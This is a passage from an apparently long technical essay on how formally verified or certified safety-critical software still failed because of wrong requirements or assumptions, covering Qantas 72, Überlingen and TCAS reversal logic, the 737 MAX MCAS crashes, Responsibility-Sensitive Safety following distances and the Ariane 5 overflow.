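| After 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | Let the value return only gradually |
| About 3 s | Normal | 2.3° | Below the trigger level | Ended the command |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. Units 2 and 3 were working normally, so the median at that moment would have been close to 2.3°. The rate limit was meant to slow down false jumps, but it made matters worse by delaying the return to the true value once the false one had entered.

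Two protective functions responded to the 26° value. One guards against a stall and could move the elevators by up to 4° in those conditions. The other counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and could add 6°. Together they produced the 10° that the flight recorder shows. A slightly larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection.

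The nose went down to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but for about two seconds nothing happened. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to its previous altitude. At 12:45:08 it pitched down again, less violently, and lost another 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed at 13:32.

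The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

Each flight control computer contains a second channel that repeats the calculations of the first and compares the results. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, so that a programming mistake in one would show up as a disagreement. However, both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the 1.2-second rule. Because their clocks differed slightly, the channels did disagree briefly during the first dive, and the system handed control of the elevators to another computer. That computer had the same rule, and it was in control when the second dive began.

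The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The same unit on the same aircraft had sent spikes for half an hour in September 2006 without any reported effect on the flight path. One such event in 28 million hours is within the regulators' limit for a "hazardous" failure. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than one in a billion hours, and an event this early makes it hard to believe that the design met it.

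### What Airbus had checked

The A330's flight control software counts as "certified" because French regulators approved it based on reviews, analysis and tests. It met the most demanding level of DO-178A, the predecessor of DO-178B.

Airbus wrote the software's functional requirements in SAO, a graphical language whose name stands for "computer-assisted specification" in French. Each symbol has an exact meaning, and strict rules govern how symbols may connect. This makes programmers less likely to misread a requirement and lets a tool generate much of the code. Airbus could also turn the requirements into a working simulation before anyone had built the computers. Engineers could feed in several hundred inputs, including airspeed and altitude, and see how the simulated aircraft responded. Later they tested the real computers on benches, on a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed,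 and in flight, where they recorded more than 10,000 quantities.

Only the safety assessment was meant to establish whether the precisely stated rule was also a good one. It ran to over 2,000 pages and listed the right hazard, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The analysts found one way this could happen, in which two units sent wrong angles at the same time, and calculated that it would occur less than once in a billion hours. They also considered failures of a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the rule could cope with all of them.

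Nobody had a reason to test two spikes in the angle of attack 1.2 seconds apart. The supplier's analysis of how its unit might fail did not mention repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. The testers confirmed that the new rule handled the situation from the 1991 test flight and reran earlier tests to make sure that nothing else had broken.

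The ATSB therefore doubts that it is useful to call this a case of incomplete requirements. A requirement that the rule withstand any failure of a single unit might not have led to any extra tests, because Airbus already believed that it did. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have helped, but only someone who had already seen the problem would have written it. The ATSB prefers to blame the safety assessment and the other design reviews.

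This is a fair objection to treating "wrong requirements" as a full explanation. It is strongest if people can check the broad requirement only by thinking of scenarios. A method that searches every scenario would have made that extra sentence worth writing, because it would have tested Airbus's belief.

### The accelerometer that came back into use

The Boeing 777 that Malaysia Airlines flew out of Perth on 1 August 2005 had a single air-data unit with spare components inside it. The unit contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, in modules isolated from one another. The aircraft could keep flying with some of these parts broken, so the airline could avoid unscheduled repairs. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* traces how this design went wrong.

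In June 2001 accelerometer number 5 failed and began giving readings that were much too high. The software detected the fault and disregarded the readings. It also stored a maintenance message, which mechanics could look up but pilots could not see. Boeing let airlines decide, on economic grounds, when to replace a unit after such a message.

The mistake was in the start-up sequence, which did not check the memory where the unit had recorded the failure. After someone switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on again, the software no longer treated accelerometer number 5 as broken. Four years later, as the aircraft climbed away from Perth, number 6 also failed, and the software began to use number 5.

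The pilots got simultaneous warnings that they were flying too slowly and too fast. The aircraft pitched up, and the indicated airspeed dropped from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth. A function in the flight control computer helped them by comparing the unit's output with a backup unit's and choosing a middle value. Engineers had considered this function unnecessary during analysis and testing.

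The error had been in the software from the beginning, and certification had not revealed it. In the early versions, other functions happened to prevent it from having any effect. The developers then changed how the software handled faults, partly to make repairs easier, which removed that accidental protection from the fourth version on. Like the A330's 1.2-second hold, the dangerous behaviour was introduced as part of an improvement.

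This software was also "certified" and complied with DO-178B. The official investigators found that its testing had been "limited to the original specification and requirements of the component", which did not include this sequence of failures. Johnson and Holloway call the result a bug, although the omission suggests a specification gap. They say that the software was required to check the status of critical components, but that the implementation of this requirement was flawed.

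The right description depends on what the documents said about restarts. If they said that the software must never again use a failed accelerometer, the code broke a written requirement, and a proof of the code against that requirement would have failed at the restart. If they didn't mention restarts, the code could have met its requirements and still been dangerous. The published accounts do not show which was the case. Rushby cites this incident as one of his examples, so "few" would be a safer description of the number of programming errors than his "none", which the public record can't support.

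### What Airbus has proved about its code

Souyris and colleagues describe several formal tools that Airbus has brought into its software development since 2001. SCADE, the successor to SAO, generates C code from diagrams. With Caveat, engineers state what each individual function must do and then prove that it does. Astrée, the static analyser, needs no such statement and tries to prove that a whole program is free of run-time errors, meaning operations whose result is undefined in C or forbidden by the programming rules, such as dividing by zero.

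*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes what it takes to get such a proof. They ran Astrée on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines, with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on a PC. The first run produced 467 alarms, and 327 remained after they adjusted some settings. One alarm was about a decimal number that might reach seven billion, too large for the whole-number variable meant to receive it.

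An engineer has to account for every alarm, because one can hide another. For example, if an integer X lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes 1/X on two successive lines, Astrée raises an alarm only on the first. It treats the program as stopping there if X is zero, so it takes X to be at least 1 on the second line. If the first alarm is a real error, the analysis has not covered what happens afterwards. The engineers aim for no alarms at all, either by giving the tool hints that it can check or by asking its developers for a more precise analysis. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues reported that Astrée had proved complete applications free of run-time errors, though Airbus was still validating the tool for use in future projects.

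These experiments are not evidence that anyone ran Astrée on the software of the Qantas aircraft. Airbus devised that aircraft's angle-of-attack rule in 1991 and 1992, about ten years before the project that produced Astrée. But it is worth asking what the tool would have made of the rule. In simplified form, the faulty step is

```
if the hold has just ended:
    value := (angle1 + angle2) / 2
```

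Astrée would check the addition, the division and the size of the result. The sum of 50.6 and 2.3 is 52.9, far below the limit for a decimal number. The divisor is always 2, so it is never zero. The counter that times the hold stops at a small number. The code therefore has no run-time error, and a sound analyser would be right to report none.

The analysis would even have covered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because Astrée lets an input take any value within a range the engineer supplies each time the program reads it. It would have established that the computers would not crash or produce a meaningless number in that situation. On Qantas 72 they did neither, but they did produce a well-defined command to dive.

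Caveat would not have helped either if the engineers had taken its input from the same design. The requirement for this function would have been "when the hold ends, return the average of units 1 and 2", and the function does that. A proved compiler would then have preserved that rule in the machine code. Each of these tools removes a way for the code to differ from the specification, so a mistake in the specification is more likely to reach the aircraft unchanged.

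The proofs are still useful. After a run-time error, flight control software may do anything, which could be far worse than what happened to Qantas 72. But the proofs don't address wrong requirements. As of 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable industrial technique for proving that a whole avionics program met the requirements its designers had written, let alone the ones they should have written.

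### Checking the requirements themselves

The obvious remedy is to analyze the rule formally before anyone turns it into code. The A330's rule is small enough to show what this would involve. The following model is an illustration, and neither Airbus nor the investigators built it.

The computers read the units every 40 milliseconds, so the 1.2-second hold lasts 30 readings and the one-second limit for rejecting a unit lasts 25. A model of the rule needs a counter for the hold, from 0 to 30, a counter for how long unit 1 has been out of line, from 0 to 25, and a note of whether unit 1 is sending a spike at the moment. That makes 31 × 26 × 2, or about 1,600 combinations. The property to check is

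G (units 2 and 3 correct → value in use close to theirs)

and the model lets unit 1 send a spike or a normal value at every reading, in any order. A model checker would explore all of this almost instantly and print the counterexample: a spike at reading 0, normal values soon afterwards, and a spike at reading 30.

The engineers would only have had to write down their assumption that the rule could withstand any failure of a single unit, which they could have done without thinking of repeated spikes. The ATSB found no evidence that they had formally stated this assumption in the safety assessment or the specification. The investigators think that systematically examining all types of input, in each mode and especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have revealed the problem. They accept that this is too much to ask for a whole flight control system, but consider it more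 reasonable for a change to one small part.

It is easy to build the right model when one knows where the fault is. Airbus had taken part in European research projects on automated safety analysis, but the ATSB thought the tools of the day would probably not find a failure caused by wrong inputs a specific time apart. Those tools started from a list of known ways in which equipment fails, and the projects had concentrated on simple, permanent faults. The small model needs no such list because it lets the faulty unit do anything. Doing the same for every component of an aircraft would make the model enormous, and the tool would report many failures that could never happen. Researchers had already complained of results too large to interpret, and they had little guidance on how to tell whether a model was adequate.

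Rushby favours infinite bounded model checking for early requirements, which are often too abstract for an ordinary model checker. The technique describes a sequence of steps as a set of constraints instead of listing states, and the constraints may involve real numbers or functions not yet defined in detail. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and violate the property. The search is bounded, meaning that it covers only sequences up to a chosen length. On the A330's rule, a search of 20 readings would have found nothing, because the second spike has to arrive at reading 30.

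Rushby also suggests a runtime monitor, a simple component that checks the safety requirement itself while the system runs and raises an alarm if it is violated. Other systems then ignore the faulty output, and the aircraft loses a function instead of obeying a wrong command. The A330's second channel was a monitor of a kind, but it checked whether two programs agreed on the rule, whereas a monitor in Rushby's sense would have checked the result against something independent of the rule. The ATSB mentions one possible check, comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. In level flight the two are about equal, so an angle of attack of 26° with the nose barely above the horizon cannot be real. The investigators also point out that every extra feature adds complexity and may introduce new errors. A monitor that wrongly cancelled the stall protection could be more dangerous than the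 fault it was meant to catch.

Airbus changed the rule. According to ATSB (2011), the new version still averages units 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. It has additional checks on whether the three units agree, and if one unit's readings oscillate, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight. Airbus also reviewed the rules for the other air data and found that several could not handle repeated spikes either, though only when one of the three units was already out of action. At NASA, by contrast, nobody had reviewed similar code for the same mistake after SPIN found the fault in the daemon.

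No rule for three units can withstand every failure. If two of them send the same wrong angle, they outvote the one that is right, and a model checker will find this failure in any version of the rule. Somebody has to exclude that case as too unlikely. Airbus did so with a figure of less than one in a billion hours, which came from the suppliers' analyses of how their units fail. Yet on the test flight of December 1991, the two sensors on the right had been wrong together.

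## Wrong assumptions about pilots

Many safety arguments depend on pilots, because designers often leave the last step to a person or count on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The pilot's behaviour is then part of what Jackson calls E, the facts about the environment. When Airbus ruled out two air-data units failing together, it could at least ask the suppliers how often one unit fails, but no supplier can give such a figure for a pilot.

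E has to describe what pilots will do, but it is easy to write what they should do instead, as a flight manual does. "The pilot responds within five seconds" could mean either. What pilots will do depends on their training, their workload, which other alarms are sounding and whom they trust. Simulators can only partly show this behavior, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

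### Coordinated advisories

Airliners in most of the world have to carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their positions and altitudes, and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when that moment is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

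Pilots have to fly the manoeuvre that TCAS calculates, and the calculation assumes that they start within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. This assumption is more important because TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft, so a pilot who goes the wrong way heads for the airspace it has just assigned to the other aircraft.

### A specification without pilots

In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) used TCAS II to show that people who are not computer scientists could read a formal specification of a complex system. Their language, RSML, describes the system as a set of states and uses true/false tables to give the conditions for moving between them. Leveson (1998) recalls in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems* that the officials and industry committee responsible for TCAS II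 liked RSML enough to adopt it for the official specification. The document ran to about 400 pages.

In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues translated a large part of a preliminary specification of the collision-avoidance system TCAS II, dated March 1993, into the input language of a model checker called SMV. They simplified most of the logic for tracking other aircraft by letting it behave arbitrarily. SMV confirmed that the system never advises a descent below 1,000 feet above the ground. It also found that the system could break its rule against advising a *faster* descent below 1,450 feet, because someone had mistyped "≤" as ">" in the specification.

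In another, more surprising counterexample, the system advises a descent, then a faster descent, then a climb. When it advises the climb, the display could still show a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this before. They had no access to later versions, so they could not tell whether either error survived.

They assumed almost nothing about pilots or aircraft, which made their results robust but limited what they could prove. For example, they could not verify that "two aircraft will not collide if the pilots follow the RAs" (resolution advisories). The specification did not describe how pilots and aircraft behave, and the tools then available for analysing continuous motion could not handle even multiplication on this scale. Researchers have since proved properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a related system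 for drones.

The preliminary specification was therefore "partly checked". The two aircraft that collided over Überlingen in 2002 carried a later version, TCAS II version 7, which was "certified". Even a complete proof of the sentence about pilots would have guaranteed nothing that night, because one crew did not follow the advisory.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau.

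| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | – |
| 43 | Crew prepares to descend | – | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | "Descend, descend"; the crew obeys | – |
| 29 | Crew acknowledges the repeated order and keeps descending | Descending | Repeats the order |
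| 22 | Descending | "Increase descent"; the crew obeys | – |
| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Misses the report |
| 8 | "Increase climb"; the descent continues | Descending | Dealing with a third aircraft |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | – |

All 71 people died. The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two desks, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning of conflicts and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

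In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. It listed the response to "climb" under "recommendations". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allowed pilots to use their "best judgement". Neither pilot at the controls had practised responding to an advisory in a simulator.

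The BFU lists the crew's descent as an immediate cause and the contradictory rules as a systemic one. In its view, TCAS makes sense only if every crew in the world follows its instructions. The designers had relied on that, but the manuals had not made it clear to pilots.

### Why TCAS never reversed the advisories

Version 7 had a provision for such a case. If an encounter gets worse, it can swap the advisories, so that the aircraft it had told to climb should now descend and vice versa. The Tupolev had started down first and, as far as the coarse altitude data show, was soon slightly below the Boeing. A reversal would have sent the Boeing up and left the Tupolev to continue down. The BFU lists the conditions, all of which had to hold:

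- The predicted separation had to be greater in the new directions than in the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The time limits left about 23 seconds for a reversal, but the two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, and with eight seconds left they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude.

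In *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar point out a deeper flaw. Each unit kept its advisory as long as it predicted the advisory would work, and the prediction assumed its own crew would obey. Because a climb would have worked if the Tupolev's crew had climbed, their unit kept advising one even though the altitude data showed the aircraft descending.

According to *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), by EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, one of its projects predicted the weakness from analysis and simulations early in 2000, more than two years before the Überlingen collision. The weakness contributed to a near-collision at Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, and EUROCONTROL also counts it as a contributing factor at Überlingen.

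The BFU does not list it among the causes. It notes that the conditions for a reversal were not met, and that the designers had set those conditions to prevent frequent reversals, because pilots would have lost trust in TCAS. That concern was legitimate, but the omission is hard to defend, because the BFU itself describes TCAS as a last line of defence against human error, and here a human error made it fail in a way that analysts had predicted.

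### Making the assumption true, or needing it less

One remedy was to get pilots to behave as the designers had assumed. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even against a controller's instructions. Such a rule removes the contradiction, but pilots may still disobey it. A news item that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum describes a near-collision near Bern in 2011, in which one crew followed its advisory at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

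There was also evidence that pilots often disobeyed advisories, so the five-second response, though reasonable as an instruction, was a poor prediction of what they would do. A radar sensor near Boston had been recording advisories and the resulting flight paths since 1994. Zeitlin and colleagues report that most pilots there failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high proportion moved in the wrong direction.

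The wording of TCAS advisories also depended on guesses about how pilots would understand it. An older version said "reduce climb, reduce climb", which some pilots heard as "climb". Version 7 replaced this with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots adjusted it the wrong way. Version 7.1 says "level off, level off".

Version 7.1 also changed the reversal logic so that it depends less on crews obeying advisories. Each unit now monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If it isn't, the unit bases its predictions on the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of on the assumption that the crew will obey. Version 7.1 also relaxes the 100-foot condition.

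Two possible guarantees show what the designers were trying to improve:

both crews obey → no collision

at least one crew obeys → no collision

The second guarantee is stronger because it assumes less obedience from pilots. Checking the rules against every possible pilot response would be useless, since no advisory can help two crews who both ignore it, so the people doing the verification must decide how much obedience to assume. Version 7's rules cannot satisfy the second guarantee because two aircraft could both keep descending until they collided, as happened over Überlingen.

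Zeitlin and colleagues measured the improvement by simulating about a million encounters per run. They counted near-collisions, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and expressed the number with TCAS as a percentage of the number without it.

| Model of air traffic | Both crews obey, either version | One crew obeys, version 7 | One crew obeys, revised logic |
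|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO standard | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

TCAS thus prevents most near-collisions even if one crew ignores it, which matters when people cite Überlingen against it. But in the European model, one crew ignoring TCAS raises the remaining risk more than elevenfold, and the revised logic removes only a small part of that increase. The revised logic did much better in simulations of encounters resembling Überlingen, where it cut near-collisions by 46%.

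Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that the old flaw would have caused one collision in Europe about every four years. They started from two incidents at one European airline in 14 months, or 4.7 per million flight hours, and put the chance that such an incident ends in a collision at 0.46%. Together these give 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. Because the incident rate rests on only two incidents, its 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from the equivalent of one collision a year to one in 30 years. EUROCONTROL's 2010 update, which used far more flight data and also included the misunderstood "adjust" advisories, estimated one collision every 7.5 years, still about ten times the tolerable rate.

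The new reversal logic had been proposed by 2004 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). EUROCONTROL's bulletin *Version 7.1 is coming* (2012) gives 1 December 2015 as the European deadline for upgrading existing aircraft. Airlines could therefore legally fly with the flaw for 15 years after analysts predicted it in 2000.

### MCAS and the pilot's part in it

Unlike TCAS, which left the manoeuvre to the pilots, MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, moved the aircraft itself and left the pilots to stop it if it was wrong. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their redesigned casings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS counteracted this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

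*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, describes the original design of MCAS. The system pushed the nose down if the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. Unlike the A330's computers, MCAS did not compare its sensors, so a single faulty one could activate it. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again.

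MCAS was certified. Boeing's safety assessment considered that it might activate when it shouldn't, and classed this as a "major" hazard in normal flight. That category is two steps below "catastrophic", and regulators allow major failures to be ten thousand times as frequent as catastrophic ones.

Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, immediately counteract it with the controls or the trim, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. Misjudging the pilots' response therefore also weakened the requirements for preventing the movement.

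A model checker would have added little, because Boeing already knew about the problem it would have found. Given the rule for MCAS and a sensor that could fail, the checker would have found a sequence in which MCAS pushed the nose down when it didn't need to. Boeing had that event on its list and believed that pilots could deal with it.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20° higher than the right. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it.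 All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and telling pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went wrong shortly after take-off, and its reading rose 59° above the right one's. After two MCAS commands, the crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them. But they had not fully trimmed the aircraft first, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, which suggests someone had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

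### Whether the pilots were to blame

The best evidence for blaming the pilots is the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, when another crew had the same false reading and nose-down commands. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, followed the existing procedure of switching off the electric trim, and flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel. Boeing could also cite FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce high control forces. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models.

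But even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They trimmed against several MCAS commands before they recognised the problem, and the captain then switched the system back on, and the fault returned. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights reacted differently from one another and that none reacted as Boeing had assumed. One reason may be that Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped when the pilots trimmed, so they could easily have thought that trimming had solved the problem.

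Pilots could respond to a wrong MCAS activation as assumed, but the safety case depended on them doing so almost every time. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, pilots could fail to respond correctly at most once in 10,000 activations for crashes to stay within one in a billion hours. Nobody has evidence that crews are that reliable in an unfamiliar emergency, and two of the three crews known to have faced a wrong activation lost control.

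Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but under easier conditions. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots handled the movement. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause it, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude disagreement warnings. In the accidents, the crews had all of these at once and several checklists to choose from, which made the situation hard to understand.

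A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but regulators still did not require them.

Some pilots may have made mistakes, but "human error" is an incomplete explanation because part of a designer's job is to find out how people respond to a failure. Even the Tupolev's crew, who went against their own manual, did something the designers could have expected some crews to do.

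### Whether it was a software failure

People disagree about whether to call the 737 MAX crashes software failures. Those who object say that MCAS did what its designers intended, that the false data came from a sensor, and that the pilots could switch MCAS off. The NTSB's account supports the first point, since it describes no programming error. The argument for calling them software failures is that without MCAS, a bad sensor would have given the crews false warnings, but nothing would have kept pushing the nose down.

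As far as the public evidence shows, MCAS was correct in Rushby's sense, meaning that it met its specification, but it was not perfect, because the specification had a gap that led to the crashes.

These two crashes also call into question Rushby's 2011 statement that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. The statement may still hold if "software error" means a programming mistake, but not if it includes software that obeys a dangerous requirement, as in these crashes, which killed 346 people. Under the broader definition, the statement was already doubtful in 2011, because EUROCONTROL had named the reversal logic as a factor at Überlingen the year before.

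Boeing's planned correction would make MCAS less dependent on the pilots. Air101 (2019) reports that, according to an FAA official, MCAS would read both sensors, would not operate if they differed by 5.5° or more, and would activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors differed by about 20° and 59° on the accident flights, so the corrected MCAS would not have operated. Changing how manufacturers justify their assumptions about pilots has been slower. In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and include them in certification. In May 2023, the industry association GAMA published a review of the human-factors recommendations that followed the crashes, and the review's stated aim was still to "open a discussion" with the certification authorities (GAMA, 2023).

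## Operating conditions the verification did not cover

Engineers make wrong assumptions about brakes, rockets and radiation as well as about pilots, who may be the least predictable part of the environment. In Jackson's formula E, S ⊢ R, the guarantee that the system meets its requirements R holds only for the environment E and the specification S that the engineers reasoned about. If the environment changes, or if someone alters the program or moves it unaltered to a different machine, the old argument remains valid but no longer applies to the system in use.

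### The gap between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for automated driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule sets the minimum distance d at which a car may follow another in the same lane:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

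Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the reaction time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking after the front car does. During that time the rear car may speed up at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The formula subtracts the front car's shortest possible stopping distance from the rear car's longest possible stopping distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is one second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

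| Part of the formula | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² | Rear car's travel before it brakes | 21 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b | Rear car's travel while braking | 60.5 m |
| v_f² / 2B | Front car's travel while braking | 25 m |
| d | 21 + 60.5 − 25 | 56.5 m |

The rear car travels at most 81.5 metres, and the front car's bumper ends up at least 56.5 + 25 = 81.5 metres from where the rear car began, which proves that the cars do not collide.

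Now give the front car better tyres, so that it brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 metres. The rear car does exactly what the rule requires, runs five metres short of road, and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. If the front car drives into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car is 25 metres short and hits it at about 51 km/h. The software has met its specification in both cases and the arithmetic is still right, but B was too low. (The numbers are invented, and there was no such crash.)

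Bad weather does not always break the guarantee. If ice limits both cars' braking to 2 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of only 42 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. If only the rear car is on ice, it needs 117 metres.

Whoever chooses B has to trade safety against usefulness. To be safe even if the front car stops dead, the rear car would have to stay 81.5 metres, or about four seconds, behind it, and on a busy road other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to regulators. They claim that a car obeying the rules will never cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one. In 2022 the engineering standards body IEEE published IEEE 2846, which sets out which assumptions about other road users safety models like theirs have to make, but not the values to use.

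### Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5

The uncrewed European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the rocket lost its guidance, swerved and broke up. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, and both ran software from Ariane 4. This software calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The first format can represent enormous numbers, but the second stops at 32,767. On Ariane 5 the horizontal bias went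 past that limit, with these results:

1. The conversion failed in the standby unit, which shut down. About a twentieth of a second later the active unit did the same.
2. The active unit put diagnostic data on the line to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements.
3. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
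4. The rocket turned more than 20° away from the airflow. The force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers who wrote the software had examined every operation that could fail in this way, including this conversion, and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes computing time, and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They reasoned that physical limits or a large margin of safety made an overflow impossible for the other three. They were right about one of these, the horizontal bias, on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 follows a different early flight path and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, a fivefold increase would have made it overflow despite the seemingly large margin.

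The calculation aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. The designers kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the Ariane 4 team could halt a countdown in its last seconds and resume quickly. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed that the function stayed because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

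Deep Space 1's managers reasoned similarly when they refused the patch for Remote Agent, but their unpatched software was going back to the same spacecraft. On Ariane, the code stayed the same while its operating conditions changed.

The inertial units count only as "certified", since they had passed qualification for Ariane 4 but nobody had proved their software correct. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so no test derived from that specification would have included it. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the real units with a program that imitated their output. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the actual software with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which means one ordinary test with that data would have revealed the problem.

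Formal analysis might not have caught the error. A sound static analyser would have raised an alarm at the conversion unless it could show that the number fitted, but engineers have to give such a tool the range of each input. With Ariane 4's range, the analyser would have proved the conversion safe, which was true for Ariane 4. Without a range, it would have flagged a variable that the engineers had already considered and decided not to protect.

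Jézéquel and Meyer argued in *Put It in the Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that the fault lay in how the project reused the software. They wanted the limit written into the code as a precondition, something that must be true before a routine runs, so that anyone reusing the routine would have to meet it. Ken Garlington, an aerospace software engineer, replied that a written precondition helps only if somebody compares it with the new trajectory or runs a test that violates it. Garlington is right that the precondition would not have been enough by itself, but it would still have been an improvement, because the original justification was not in the source code, where the people reusing the code were most likely to look.

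### The A320 upset of October 2025

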